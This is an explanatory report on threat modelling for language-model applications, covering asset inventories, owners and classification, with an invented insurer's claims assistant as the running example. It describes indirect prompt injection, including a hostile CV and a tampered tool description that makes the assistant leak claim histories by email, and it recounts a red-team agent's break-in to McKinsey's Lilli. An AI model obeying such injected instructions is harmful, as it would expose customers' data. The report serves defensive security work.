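# Threat modelling for AI systems: listing assets, assigning owners and classifying content before looking for threats

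## Background: how threat modelling works and what an AI application contains

Threat modelling is the practice of describing a system, asking what could go wrong with it, and deciding what to do about it. The resulting structured account is called a threat model. Software teams benefit most from threat modelling early, while the design is still easy to change. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners and researchers defined the practice as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". People work from a drawing or written description of the system and link each threat to some part of it. W3C, the web's standards body, contrasts this with ordinary risk analysis in its draft *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026). A couple can list the risks of their wedding without drawing the venue, the vendors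 and the invitation software, whereas a threat model always refers to particular components.

Some of the vocabulary of threat modelling dates from *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), an internal Microsoft paper. It defines a threat as any possible event, malicious or otherwise, that would have an undesirable effect on a system's resources. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets the event happen, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit the flaw. If a login page sends passwords across a network without encrypting them, the missing encryption is the vulnerability, capturing a password and logging in with it is the attack, and the threat is that someone impersonates a user. An asset is anything whose disclosure, alteration or loss would cause harm, or that protects or leads to something else of value. The password is an asset of the second kind because it gives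 access to the user's account.

### OWASP's process and Shostack's four questions

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a foundation whose volunteers publish free guidance on software security. Its current threat modelling process has four steps: set the scope, identify what can go wrong, choose countermeasures or otherwise manage the risk, and assess the work. OWASP's *CRV2 AppThreatModeling*, an older page in the foundation's archived wiki, has only three steps and omits the final assessment. OWASP's *Threat Modeling toolkit*, a page in its guide for developers, still lists the older three. The archived page remains worth reading for its detailed example, a college library's website.

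The older process begins with "decompose the application", which means working out how people use the application and how it interacts with everything outside it. Use cases record what each kind of user does. On the library site, students and staff search for books, staff also request them, and librarians add books and create accounts. Entry points are the places where an outsider can interact with the application or feed it data, such as the login page. The library's assets include login details and personal data, as well as less tangible things such as the site's round-the-clock availability and the ability to create users. Trust levels are the access rights that the application grants to users, from anonymous visitors to database administrators, and to accounts that only software uses.

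These lists become useful when someone compares them. In the library's threat model, librarians, administrators and a few software accounts may access personal data, but students may not. Yet anyone on the internet can reach the login page. There is a route from that page to the personal data if the site passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database. The visitor can then type a fragment of a database command, and the database may run it, bypassing the login check or changing a table. This is called SQL injection, after the language programs use to send commands to databases.

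After finding such threats, a team ranks them, commonly by likelihood and impact, and deals with the worst first. OWASP now warns against ranking threats too early, since a team can't identify the most important ones before finding them. The team then has four broad options for each threat. It can mitigate the threat, as the library would by checking visitors' input before it reaches the database. It can also eliminate the threat by removing the feature, transfer it to someone else, or accept it. Elimination is easy to overlook. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, imagines a team noticing that its signup process collects pictures of identity documents, which it must protect but never uses again. The sensible response is to stop collecting them.

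Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, developed that framework's four questions between 2006 and 2014. OWASP prints them alongside its own steps, and the two sets correspond as follows.

| Question | OWASP's current step | OWASP's archived step |
|---|---|---|
| What are we working on? | Set the scope of the assessment | Decompose the application |
| What can go wrong? | Identify what can go wrong | Determine and rank threats |
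| What are we going to do about it? | Identify countermeasures or manage risk | Determine countermeasures and mitigation |
| Did we do a good job? | Assess the work | None |

The entries in the first row differ in scope. "Decompose the application" implies taking apart the whole thing, whereas Shostack chose "working on" over "building" so that a team could examine only the feature it is changing. OWASP's current wording allows for either. The last question also varies. In the Manifesto's version, which OWASP sometimes uses, it is whether the team did a "good enough" job. Shostack first meant the question as a mechanical check (is there a diagram, did we find threats, did we fix them?) and later widened it to whether the work was effective and efficient. A team can assess its work more easily if it wrote down its assumptions. OWASP's *Threat modeling in practice* lists them among the usual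 contents of a threat model, so that people can challenge them as circumstances change.

### Drawing the system and searching it with STRIDE

Most teams answer the first question with a data-flow diagram, a drawing of a system's processes, data stores, outside parties and the flows between them. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* says these diagrams are popular because they are simple and because threats tend to follow data. The standard notation has five elements.

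- A process, which is a circle, receives data and changes or redirects it. A web service is one.
- A data store, two parallel lines, holds data permanently or for a while. Databases and files are stores.
- An external entity, a rectangle, is a person or system outside the team's direct control.
- A data flow, an arrow, shows data moving between the other elements.
- A trust boundary, a dotted line, marks where content or requests pass between parts that are trusted to different degrees.

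*Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues on Microsoft's method, is the source for these shapes. The descriptions follow Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements*. Some newer diagrams use rounded rectangles for processes and cylinders for data stores.

Hernan and colleagues worked through the example of a fictional company, Fabrikam, whose salespeople send accounting files from their laptops to a central server that analyses them for weekly reports. Their first diagram showed a database that received data but had no readers. People who read sales figures can leak them, so the diagram needed to include readers, even though the customer had not mentioned any and a designer might have considered them out of scope. One of their rules of thumb is therefore that every data store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads from it. Another is that there must be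 a process between a person and a disk, because data never passes directly from one to the other. They also redrew the salespeople's laptops as plain external entities, because an attacker does not have to use the company's software to contact its server.

With the diagram done, the team needs a way to search it for threats. STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg described in 1999, is a list of six threat categories whose initials form the name. The definitions below follow Microsoft's, and the examples all come from Fabrikam.

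| Category | Meaning | Property at stake | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be another person or system | Authentication | A false server poses as Fabrikam's and collects the sales files |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Integrity | Someone alters sales figures as they cross the internet |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | Non-repudiation | A salesperson overwrites old figures and later denies it |
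| Information disclosure | Exposing data to people who should not see it | Confidentiality | A competitor obtains the list of salespeople |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable to its proper users | Availability | An attacker blocks the server on the last day of the quarter |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights that nobody granted | Authorisation | An outsider gets the server to run the outsider's own code |

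In the scheme that Hernan and colleagues used, a process can suffer all six categories of threat, but other elements are open to only some of them. Data flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and external entities to spoofing and repudiation. A diagram with one process, one data store, one external entity and two data flows therefore yields seventeen combinations to consider (six for the process, three for the store, two for the external entity and three for each flow). Finding a threat matters much more than categorising it correctly. Deleting a salesperson's computer from Fabrikam's list could count as tampering or as denial of service, and Hernan and colleagues advised readers not to worry about which.

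They also acknowledged that working through every combination proves nothing about the system as a whole, because parts that are safe alone can be unsafe together. Threats often appear only when someone joins systems whose designers made different assumptions, and an application built around a language model joins many such systems.

### One request through a language-model application

A language model is a program that takes in text and extends it one piece at a time, with each piece a plausible continuation of what came before. Training on a very large body of writing sets the numbers inside the model, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its maker's permission.

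This report's running example is an invented insurer whose 200 claims staff use an assistant built on such a model. A supplier hosts the model on its own computers. The assistant searches policy documents and claims files. It has one tool that edits claim records and another that emails customers, and it copies every conversation to an outside monitoring service. These details stay the same throughout the report.

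Suppose a claims handler at an insurer asks whether a customer's policy covers a burst pipe, and wants the answer noted on the claim. The handler's text goes first to the application, which is ordinary software under the insurer's control. The application adds a system prompt to the model's context. This is a set of standing instructions, perhaps to rely on the policy wording and write in plain English. The next step is retrieval, in which the application finds stored passages relevant to the request and inserts them into the context. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* describes the usual arrangement, in which software has already split the documents into passages and stored each with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so the application can fetch the passages that best match the question.

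The context is all the text and other input given to a model for one response: instructions, conversation, retrieved passages and tool results. The handler typed a sentence or two, but the context may run to several pages, most of which the handler never sees. For this reason, OWASP describes retrieval as "a second, mostly invisible input channel".

The application now sends the context to the supplier. Encryption can protect it on the way, but the model has to process readable text, so the insurer's data exists unencrypted on the supplier's computers. The supplier may well guard those computers better than the insurer could. The model returns either an answer or a request, in a set format, to use a tool, which is a function that lets the application do more than display text. If the model requests a change to a claim record, the application, not the model, makes the edit, with whatever permissions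 the insurer gave the tool, and adds the result to the context. It then calls the model again for a closing reply, which appears on the handler's screen.

Developers usually keep a prompt log, which records what went into a model and what came out, with details such as time, user and model version. They use it to find faults and judge the quality of answers. The insurer's monitoring service receives its own copy of the conversation.

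Prompt injection is manipulating a model with instructions placed in its input. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker hides them in material that the application will later put into the context, and doesn't need access to the application. One of OWASP's examples is a job applicant's CV that software pastes into a prompt. Prompt injection resembles the library's SQL injection in that both make a system treat supplied text as a command.

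An agent is a system in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, often over many steps. OWASP treats this as a matter of degree. The least agentic systems only perform actions, more agentic ones also plan, the next also run in loops, and the most agentic do all of this without human intervention. The claims assistant is an agent because it has tools that change records and send messages. Prompt injection can therefore do more harm here than in a system without tools, where it might produce only a bad answer.

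### Why "protect the model" is a poor place to start

A company that trains its own models has good reason to guard them, because training a large model can cost millions of dollars and a thief who copies the weights takes the result of that spending. The insurer rents its model and has no weights to steal. OWASP provides questions for working out which threats apply to a system, and they cover model theft only for organisations that train or adapt a model themselves. When the supplier runs the model, it is also responsible for preventing tampering with it, and the customer's part is to choose a supplier it has reason to trust.

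An insurer that set out only to "protect the model" would therefore find little to do, even though it holds prompts, documents, credentials and customers' records that need protecting. OWASP states that the customer of a hosted model remains responsible for all the parts of the application on its own side, including what the tools are allowed to do. It also separates threats to AI-specific assets, which its AI guidance covers, from threats to everything else, such as an ordinary user database, for which it refers readers to existing security guidance. The claims records belong to the second group. They would be valuable even if the insurer had never bought an assistant, but the assistant has given people a new way to reach them.

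OWASP summarises the argument as "The model is not the system." Conclusions about a model's security do not automatically apply to the application, retrieval, tools or deployment around it. A supplier might test its model thoroughly and find that it refuses nearly every improper request, but those tests would not show whether the insurer's search function returns claims files that a particular handler has no right to open. OWASP notes that this failure is common because an application's search index rarely enforces the same access rules as the system the documents came from.

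The model's behaviour still matters to a customer. Some models may resist injected instructions better than others, and OWASP advises buyers to look at test results, or commission tests, before deciding whether a supplier has done enough. But it also advises them to assume that some injections will get past the model's training and any filters, and so to limit the damage a manipulated model can do. Those limits are mostly permissions, approvals and restrictions on data, which the insurer can set without access to the weights.

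For a first pass, OWASP recommends drawing how data, instructions and actions flow through the system, listing the components at each step, and assigning an owner or supplier to each. Practitioners disagree about how much a threat model should rely on a list of assets, but such a list at least helps a customer who rents a model focus on things they control.

An owner is the named person or role with authority to decide an asset's classification, access, retention and accepted risk. A custodian is the team or supplier that stores or operates the asset according to the owner's decisions, so a monitoring company can hold the insurer's conversations without owning them. Classification is a recorded judgement of how much harm would result if some content were disclosed, altered or lost. The insurer uses four levels for confidentiality (public, internal, confidential and restricted) and two for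 integrity (trusted and untrusted). The two scales are independent, so a stranger's letter about an injury may be both restricted and untrusted. A label is a mark that records a piece of content's classification and stays with the content as it moves.

Adversary capability is the extent to which an attacker can read, change, add to or withhold an asset. For example, an attacker might be able to add a document to a collection that the assistant searches but not read or change anything already there.

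## Breaking an AI system into assets

Before looking for threats, a team needs an inventory of the assets it is trying to protect. Published lists can save some of the work, but they were written with particular kinds of system in mind, and none of the three below would cover the insurer's claims assistant by itself.

### Three published lists

The OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* lists twelve assets for organisations to add to their existing security programmes. Eight concern a model and how the organisation builds or obtains it. They include training data, the model's weights, engineers' notes on their experiments, and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the model's size). The other four are the model's input, its output, its intended behaviour, and "augmentation data", OWASP's term for anything the application automatically inserts into the context, such as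 a system prompt or a retrieved document. A company that rents its model will mostly be concerned with these four.

*Threat Modeling for AI*, by Intel employees Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), proposes eight asset types. Six are inputs, outputs, output details (such as confidence scores), datasets, model parameters and hyperparameters. The other two are the criteria for judging a model and the results, both of which come from testing and monitoring. The paper's examples of criteria repeat its examples of inputs, presumably by mistake. A minimum accuracy score would be an example of a criterion.

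Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* has a shorter list of a different kind, with five assets: users' safety, their trust in the system, the privacy and security of sensitive data, the integrity of instructions and context, and the integrity of an agent's actions and their effects.

| What needs protecting | OWASP AI Exchange | Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues | Microsoft |
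|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts and retrieved text | Augmentation data | Inputs; stored collections are datasets | Integrity of instructions and context |
| Users' own prompts | Model input | Inputs | Sensitive data |
| Training data | Separate entries for training, validation, test and external data | Datasets | No entry |
| Weights | The model | Model parameters | No entry |
| Test results | Partly, as notes on experiments | Validation or monitoring results | No entry |
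| Actions through tools | Partly, as model output | Partly, as outputs | Integrity of agent actions |
| Tool credentials | No entry | No entry | No entry |
| Users' safety and trust | No entry | No entry | One entry each |

OWASP deliberately leaves out ordinary assets, so a team using only its list would miss the insurer's claim records. In the Intel paper, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues apply their method to an agent that writes software. They list the agent's credentials and the environment in which it runs commands, but neither belongs to any of their eight asset types. Microsoft mentions databases and credentials only to say that AI systems have assets beyond these familiar ones, and it has no entry for weights or training data.

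Safety and trust are awkward entries in an asset list because they have no specific location on a system diagram. Microsoft argues that teams under-protect such abstract assets and that failures there do the most lasting damage, though it offers no data for this. Its list is probably most useful as a source of questions. For example, Microsoft suggests asking what the system should never do. If the insurer answers that the assistant should never email a customer a settlement offer that no handler has approved, the team can identify several concrete assets, including the email tool's credential and the record of the handler's approval, with safety and trust as the reasons they matter.

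### Components and dependencies

"Input" is too broad an entry for most decisions because it covers everything in the context. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues therefore divide each asset type into components and treat each component as an asset. The components of the input include each part of the context and the descriptions of tools.

A tool description is a short text explaining what a tool does and when the model should use it. The insurer's email tool might have the description "Sends a message to the policyholder named on the claim". The application puts this text into the context along with everything else, so the model may treat it as an instruction. Someone who added a sentence with an instruction to include the claim's full history in every email could change how the model deals with every handler's question without seeing any of them. The risk is greater when a company takes a tool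 from an outside supplier, because the supplier may also write the description.

Two assets have a dependency when changing one affects the other. For example, training data affects the model, and the input affects the output. Test results can affect the hyperparameters that engineers choose for the next round of training. The first asset need not be present in the second, as a component would be, so a company can deploy a model without its training data. The second asset can still expose secrets from the first. Models memorise some of their training data, and an attacker may be able to infer parts of it by studying a model's behaviour.

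The insurer has a long chain of dependencies even though it doesn't train any models. A letter in a claims file is split into passages in the search index, one passage enters the model's context, and the model uses that context to produce an answer, which may lead to a change in a claim record. If the assistant can also search the notes on that record, it may later retrieve its own mistake and treat it as evidence.

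Dependencies also matter when a team deletes a source document or restricts access to it. OWASP warns that neither step automatically removes the passages and saved answers derived from the document, or the passages' embeddings, the lists of numbers that the search relies on. If the inventory lists only "claims files", a team could delete a customer's file and leave most of its text in the index.

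### Following one request

A team can find most of its assets by tracing a single request, ideally a real one run on a test system, and recording every place where the system stores or assembles content. Microsoft advises modelling the system as it actually operates, because design documents tend to simplify. It also treats prompt assembly as a security boundary in its own right, since unstated assumptions about what to trust build up there.

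For the handler's question about a burst pipe, the procedure runs as follows.

1. The question reaches the application. The team records the question and the saved conversation, which the application keeps so that the handler can ask a follow-up.
2. The application fetches the system prompt. The prompt might be in the source code, a settings file or a database, and the team notes which, because the location determines who can change it.
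3. The application searches for relevant passages. This adds the policy documents, the claims files and the search index to the inventory. If an outside company converts the question into an embedding, that company receives the question too.
4. The application assembles the context. The context may exist for only a second or two, but it deserves an entry because it brings the instructions, the question and the claims data together. A log of the model's final input would preserve all of it.
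5. The supplier's model processes the context. The team asks what the supplier logs, who or what monitors it, and for how long the supplier keeps it.
6. The model requests a change to the claim. The team adds the tool's description, the credential with which the application makes the change, and the claim record itself.
7. The answer appears on the screen, and the application sends a copy of the conversation to the monitoring service. The copy gets its own entry.

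Tracing one request won't reveal every asset. The insurer's software built the search index before the handler asked anything, so the team also has to follow a document from its arrival to its place in the index. Tracing a request that uses the email tool will add a second credential and the messages that leave the company. The team should also deliberately make a component fail. OWASP notes that when retrieval or an access check fails, some systems return an old saved answer or skip the filtering, and the team may not have known that the saved answers existed.

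### When to split an entry

An inventory could have one entry for "data" or a million entries for individual emails. A workable rule is to split an entry only when its parts have different owners, classifications or access routes. An entry exists so that someone can make a decision about it, such as who may read it or how long to keep it. If two parts of an entry need different decisions, a single decision will be wrong for at least one of them. None of the three published lists contains this rule.

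"The prompt" fails this test. The insurer's developers write the system prompt, a handler types the question, and a retrieved passage may come from a letter that a stranger wrote. Each of these needs its own entry. Four hundred policy documents need only one entry if the same department maintains them and all staff may read them.

Access routes are the easiest of the three differences to miss. Nearly everything in a search index is also in the documents, so a team might list both as one asset. OWASP treats the index as a separate asset because someone who can write to it directly can change what the model receives without changing any document. A permission check on the document library would not prevent this.

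Splitting a system into more assets creates more work, since every new entry needs an owner and regular review. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues deliberately analyse threats by asset type and leave components to each team, so that the same analysis can serve many products. That approach suits a catalogue of attacks, but a team deciding who may edit its own system prompt needs a more detailed list of assets.

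### Assets that teams often miss

Some assets are easy to overlook because developers think of them as by-products or settings. For example, OWASP describes attacks that try to reconstruct the original text from embeddings, even though embeddings look like meaningless numbers. These attacks require only read access to the stored embeddings, not access to the model. The index of claims files may therefore need to be kept as secret as the files.

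Memory is whatever an assistant saves from one exchange and uses in a later one. It may hold only the current conversation, or it may include facts kept across many sessions. False information that enters lasting memory today can affect an answer next month, when the reader has no way of knowing where the information came from. In some systems, other agents read the same memory, so the error spreads to them too.

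Credentials for tools are conventional secrets, but they matter more when an assistant uses them. The claims assistant's credential for editing records may work on every claim, even if the handler using the assistant can open only a few. Teams may list the tool as a feature and leave its credential off the asset list.

Test results belong in the inventory because they describe the system's weaknesses. If the insurer's developers find twenty questions that make the assistant reveal another customer's details, the file containing those questions is more useful to an attacker than most of the documents the assistant searches. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues make the same point about records of a model's biases and unusual failures. Those records are often kept in a shared folder or issue tracker that has far looser access controls than the production system.

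Prompt templates are reusable texts into which an application inserts a question or a passage. They control the model's behaviour much as code controls other software, though teams often treat them as just wording. Prompt logs can contain nearly everything else on the list, and how long to keep them is a separate decision.

### The exposure of McKinsey's assistant

An incident in early 2026 involved several of these overlooked assets. On 28 February, the security company CodeWall directed an AI agent at Lilli, an assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey had built for its staff. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent had no password or inside knowledge, and within two hours it could read and change the whole production database. The flaw was SQL injection, the same kind of weakness as in OWASP's college library, in a part of the system that didn't check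 who was calling.

CodeWall reported that its agent could reach 46.5 million chat messages in readable form, 57,000 user accounts and 3.68 million passages that Lilli used for retrieval. It also found 95 configurations containing system prompts and model settings. The system prompts were in the same database as the messages, so an attacker could have rewritten the assistant's instructions for everyone who used it. CodeWall did not report rewriting them or accessing any model's weights.

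McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the vulnerability. The company said it fixed the problem within hours. It also said an investigation supported by an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. McKinsey neither confirmed nor disputed CodeWall's figures. The two accounts are compatible if CodeWall counted the data its agent could have read, while McKinsey described only what was actually read.

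CodeWall's totals warrant caution because it sells this kind of testing, and its founder told the Financial Times (*McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*) that he was its only employee. Kiledjian (2026) considered the vulnerability credible but the evidence for its claimed scope incomplete. CodeWall's figure of 728,000 exposed files is disputed. The Financial Times described a list of file names, and a person close to McKinsey told the newspaper that the files were in separate storage and "never at risk". File names can be sensitive too, but the names and the files had different access routes, so they belong in separate inventory entries.

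Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian company Dream11, told The Stack that the flaw "wasn't an AI vulnerability at its core". That seems right, and testing the model would not have found it. But the consequences did depend on the AI system. A company that recorded its database as a single asset called "chat history" would have prepared for a leak of conversations, but might never have considered that the same flaw let someone change the assistant's instructions.

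### Bills of materials for AI

Software companies already exchange a kind of inventory called a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used component, a company can search its SBOMs to see which of its products use that component. An AI bill of materials extends the list to models and datasets.

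The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. People traditionally associated CycloneDX with security and SPDX with licensing, but Drukarev (2025), in *What's New in CycloneDX 1.7*, says this distinction has faded. CycloneDX is an OWASP project and a formal standard. The standard's second edition, Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025), appeared in December 2025, and its scope statement covers machine-learning models as well as software, hardware and services. In March 2026, a working group published the first edition of OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (2026).

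Governments have encouraged the idea without requiring it. Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) traces official support to 2023, when CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that SBOMs should include AI models and the data they depend on. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary set of minimum contents in seven groups, covering the bill itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance measures. The entry for each model includes its name, version, producer, licence and training, and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. In July, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updated the general baseline for software. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), a co-author of that guidance, notes that AI systems may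 need further elements.

The insurer could use such a bill to complete its entry for the hosted model and to notice when the supplier changes versions. The hash would be less useful because the insurer never receives the model file. The G7 group's entry for data usage may be more useful, because it can link to documents on what the supplier logs and whether it uses customers' data to improve the model.

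A bill of materials is still a poor substitute for the inventory in a threat model. It describes the components used to build a system, but much of what the insurer needs to protect arrives after the system is built. A bill can list the assistant's database and describe the flows to it, but it would not ordinarily list the conversation a handler had on Tuesday or record that one claims file contains a medical report. It also names the producer of a component, who may have no authority over how the insurer uses that component.

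Version 2.0 of CycloneDX should narrow the gap. OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* gave autumn 2026 as the planned release date and December as the expected date of Ecma's approval. The new version can represent trust boundaries, data flows and whole threat models. It can also record the kinds of personal data a product handles, which tools an agent may call and where the agent needs human approval. Someone would still have to work out what to enter, but a supplier could then pass the information to a customer in a form the customer's software can read.

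### When the weights are a principal asset

The argument against starting with the model applies to companies that rent one, not to developers that train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The OWASP AI Exchange notes that a model's parameters are often intellectual property and that attackers who obtain them can use them to prepare attacks through the model's input. Attackers can try thousands of prompts on their own copy, where the developer cannot see or limit the attempts, and then use the successful ones against the public service. The developer also cannot disable stolen parameters the way it can replace a stolen password.

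For such a developer, the weights belong at or near the top of the inventory. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues instead call the dataset the most critical and sensitive asset of any AI system, because the model derives from it. The two views overlap, since stolen weights may also reveal some of the training data.

The developer still has to split the entry for the weights by copy. Training software constantly changes the weights, while software that answers users' requests only needs to read them, so the working copy and the deployed copy should have different permissions. Backups and test copies may have their own permissions. The credentials that give access to each copy also need entries, as do customers' prompts.

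A company that downloads a model with public weights falls between the developer and the insurer. It doesn't need to keep the weights secret, but it needs to know that nobody has tampered with its copy. If it trains the model further on claims files, the new weights may contain customers' details and need to be kept confidential. The insurer would have to revise its inventory if it did this.

### An inventory for the claims assistant

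The table below applies the procedure and the splitting rule to the insurer's assistant. The system prompt and tool descriptions share an entry because the same developers write both and keep them in the same settings. The two tool credentials are separate because one changes internal records and the other sends messages outside the company. Claims files are the letters, reports and photographs that the assistant searches, while claim records are the structured entries that its tool can edit. The last two columns are blank because tracing a request's path isn't enough to decide what goes in them.

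| Asset | Where it exists | Why it matters | Owner | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | Application's settings | They affect every answer and action | | |
| Saved conversations | Application's database | They contain customers' details and enter later contexts | | |
| Policy documents | Document library | Answers about cover depend on them | | |
| Claims files | Claims system | They contain personal details and text from outsiders | | |
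| Index of policy documents | Search service | It determines which policy wording the model receives | | |
| Index of claims files | Search service | Its passages and embeddings can reveal the files | | |
| Assembled context | Application, then supplier's computers | It combines instructions, questions and claims data | | |
| Credential for editing claims | Application's store of secrets | It allows changes to claim records | | |
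| Credential for sending email | Application's store of secrets | It allows messages in the insurer's name | | |
| Claim records | Claims database | Payments and decisions depend on them | | |
| Emails to customers | Email system and customers' inboxes | Customers act on them, and the insurer can't recall them | | |
| Test questions and results | Developers' shared files | They reveal known weaknesses | | |
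| Conversations at the monitoring service | Outside company's computers | They are a second copy of customers' details | | |
| Prompts and answers that the supplier keeps | Supplier's logs | They may outlast the insurer's own copies | | |
| Hosted model | Supplier's computers | A new version may change the assistant's behaviour | | |

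## Assigning an owner to every asset

Tracing a request shows where the claims assistant's assets are, but not who is allowed to decide what happens to them. The developers who built the search index know which server holds it, but they have no authority to decide who may read customers' medical reports.

### What an owner decides

ISO/IEC 27001, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), is the international standard for managing information security. It requires an inventory of information and related assets that includes their owners. Ownership here means approved management responsibility rather than property rights, according to O'Reilly's *Asset Management*, a chapter from a guide to the ISO standards.

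A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, gives owners nine duties. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, reproduces them in *Control 5.9, Inventory of Information and Other Associated Assets*. Owners make sure that the organisation lists the asset and its supporting components, classifies and protects it, and reviews the classification periodically. They also make sure that there are rules for acceptable use, that access restrictions work and match the classification, and that staff delete the asset securely. They help to identify and manage its risks, and support the people who handle the information. The duties cover how to delete an asset but not when, which asset owners at the insurer also decide.

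Most of these duties require the owner only to make sure that something happens, so other people can do the work. Suppose the head of claims decides that handlers may see only the files of claims they are working on. The team that runs the search service stores the index and is its custodian. An engineer maintains a filter that removes other customers' passages from the results. The filter is a control, a measure that reduces a risk. If it breaks one evening, the engineer repairs it, but the head of claims decides whether the assistant may keep running without it until morning.

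The EU's code of practice for providers of general-purpose AI models separates responsibilities in a similar way across a whole company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that the code tells providers to allocate: risk ownership, oversight, support and monitoring, and assurance.

ISO/IEC 27001 also has risk owners, who approve the plan for dealing with a risk and accept whatever risk remains. One risk can involve several assets with different owners. For a single application, the simplest choice of risk owner is usually the owner of the asset that would be harmed most.

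### Dividing duties with a supplier

OWASP distinguishes three ways of obtaining a model. An organisation can use one that a supplier hosts, as the insurer does. It can run a model from elsewhere on computers it controls, or it can train or adapt a model itself. The main duties in each case are as follows.

| Duty | Supplier hosts the model | Customer runs an outside model | Customer trains or adapts a model |
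|---|---|---|---|
| Securing the application, prompts, retrieved data, tool permissions and monitoring | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Patching and isolating the model's software, and providing enough computing capacity | Supplier | Customer | Customer |
| Checking that the model files are genuine | Supplier | Customer | Customer |
| Securing training data, evaluating the trained model and deciding to release it | Supplier | Model's producer | Customer |

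The table simplifies some cases. When a customer adapts a model that a supplier hosts, the two share the duties in the lower rows. A customer that runs an outside model still depends on the producer for the model's origin and maintenance, which the customer can investigate but not control. If the insurer brought its model in-house to keep claims data off a supplier's computers, it would also take on patching and isolation, and would need to assign owners for both.

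OWASP recommends recording responsibilities for each component, because one product may combine all three arrangements. In its example, a single request involves a hosted language model, a classifier the company runs itself, and an embedding model the company has trained further. If a company labelled the whole product "supplier-hosted", its staff might not realise that patching the classifier was their job.

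### What the UK code and the ETSI standard require

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out thirteen principles for organisations that build, run or supply data to AI systems. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, based its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) on the code. ETSI published a first version in April 2025 and adopted the full European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. The code and the ETSI standard have nearly identical provisions on assets, threats and suppliers.

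| Subject | Requirements ("shall") | Recommendations ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Keep a comprehensive inventory that includes how assets depend on each other; track assets and control their versions | Keep an audit log of changes to system prompts |
| Threats | Analyse threats and manage risks, including when someone adds or changes a setting | Review the threat model regularly and cover attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data |
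| Threats that developers cannot resolve | Tell the organisation that runs the system, which tells its users | Describe the risk, its possible effects and what to do about it |
| Suppliers | Investigate an outside provider before working with it | Make sure the provider follows the same rules, and get assurance that it can deal with the risks it is responsible for |

Both documents assign these provisions to groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system, and System Operators deploy it. ETSI's definition of a System Operator also covers ongoing maintenance. Data Custodians control the data's permissions and integrity, and include whoever sets policy on its use. They are therefore closer to owners than to custodians in the sense used for the claims assistant, so a team that copies the term into its inventory could easily give authority to the wrong people.

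One organisation can belong to several groups. The insurer built the application, runs it and controls the claims files, so it is probably a Developer, a System Operator and a Data Custodian. These groups help divide work between the insurer and its model supplier, but they do not determine whether the head of claims or the head of underwriting decides who may read a document. Neither the UK code nor the ETSI standard requires a named owner for each asset, so an organisation could satisfy the inventory provision with a complete asset list without owners' names.

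### Which of these duties are binding

The UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary. The government said it would update the code to match ETSI's standard, but as of May 2026 the code's web page listed no changes since publication. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the ETSI standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Adoption makes it a national standard, not a law. ISO/IEC 27001 binds only organisations that choose to follow it or promise to in a contract.

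On 12 October 2026, the UK government said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* that it would consider protections against AI risks through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an amendment a week later, and that secondary legislation and consultation will follow. The amendment concerns learning from AI security incidents, not asset ownership.

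Some places already legally require financial firms to record asset owners. The *2023 DFS Cybersecurity Regulation* (2023), from New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), requires the firms it covers to keep an inventory of their information systems, with a method for tracking each asset's owner, location and classification where applicable. Firms must also set how often they update the inventory. In the EU, article 4 of Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, the European Commission's *ICT asset management policy* (2024), requires financial entities to record the owner and classification of each information and communication technology asset.

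A firm could comply with such a rule and still leave most of an assistant's assets without owners. *New Cybersecurity Reg Compliance Tool*, a notice from the insurance agents' association Big I New York, told members that the New York duty covered every insurance agency and that they had until 1 November 2025 to comply. It offered them a workbook with room for 100 devices. An inventory of devices would include the server that holds a system prompt, but not the prompt itself.

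### Assets that end up without an owner

Asking who created an asset or which department it belongs to usually identifies its owner, but for some of an AI assistant's assets, these questions have several answers or none.

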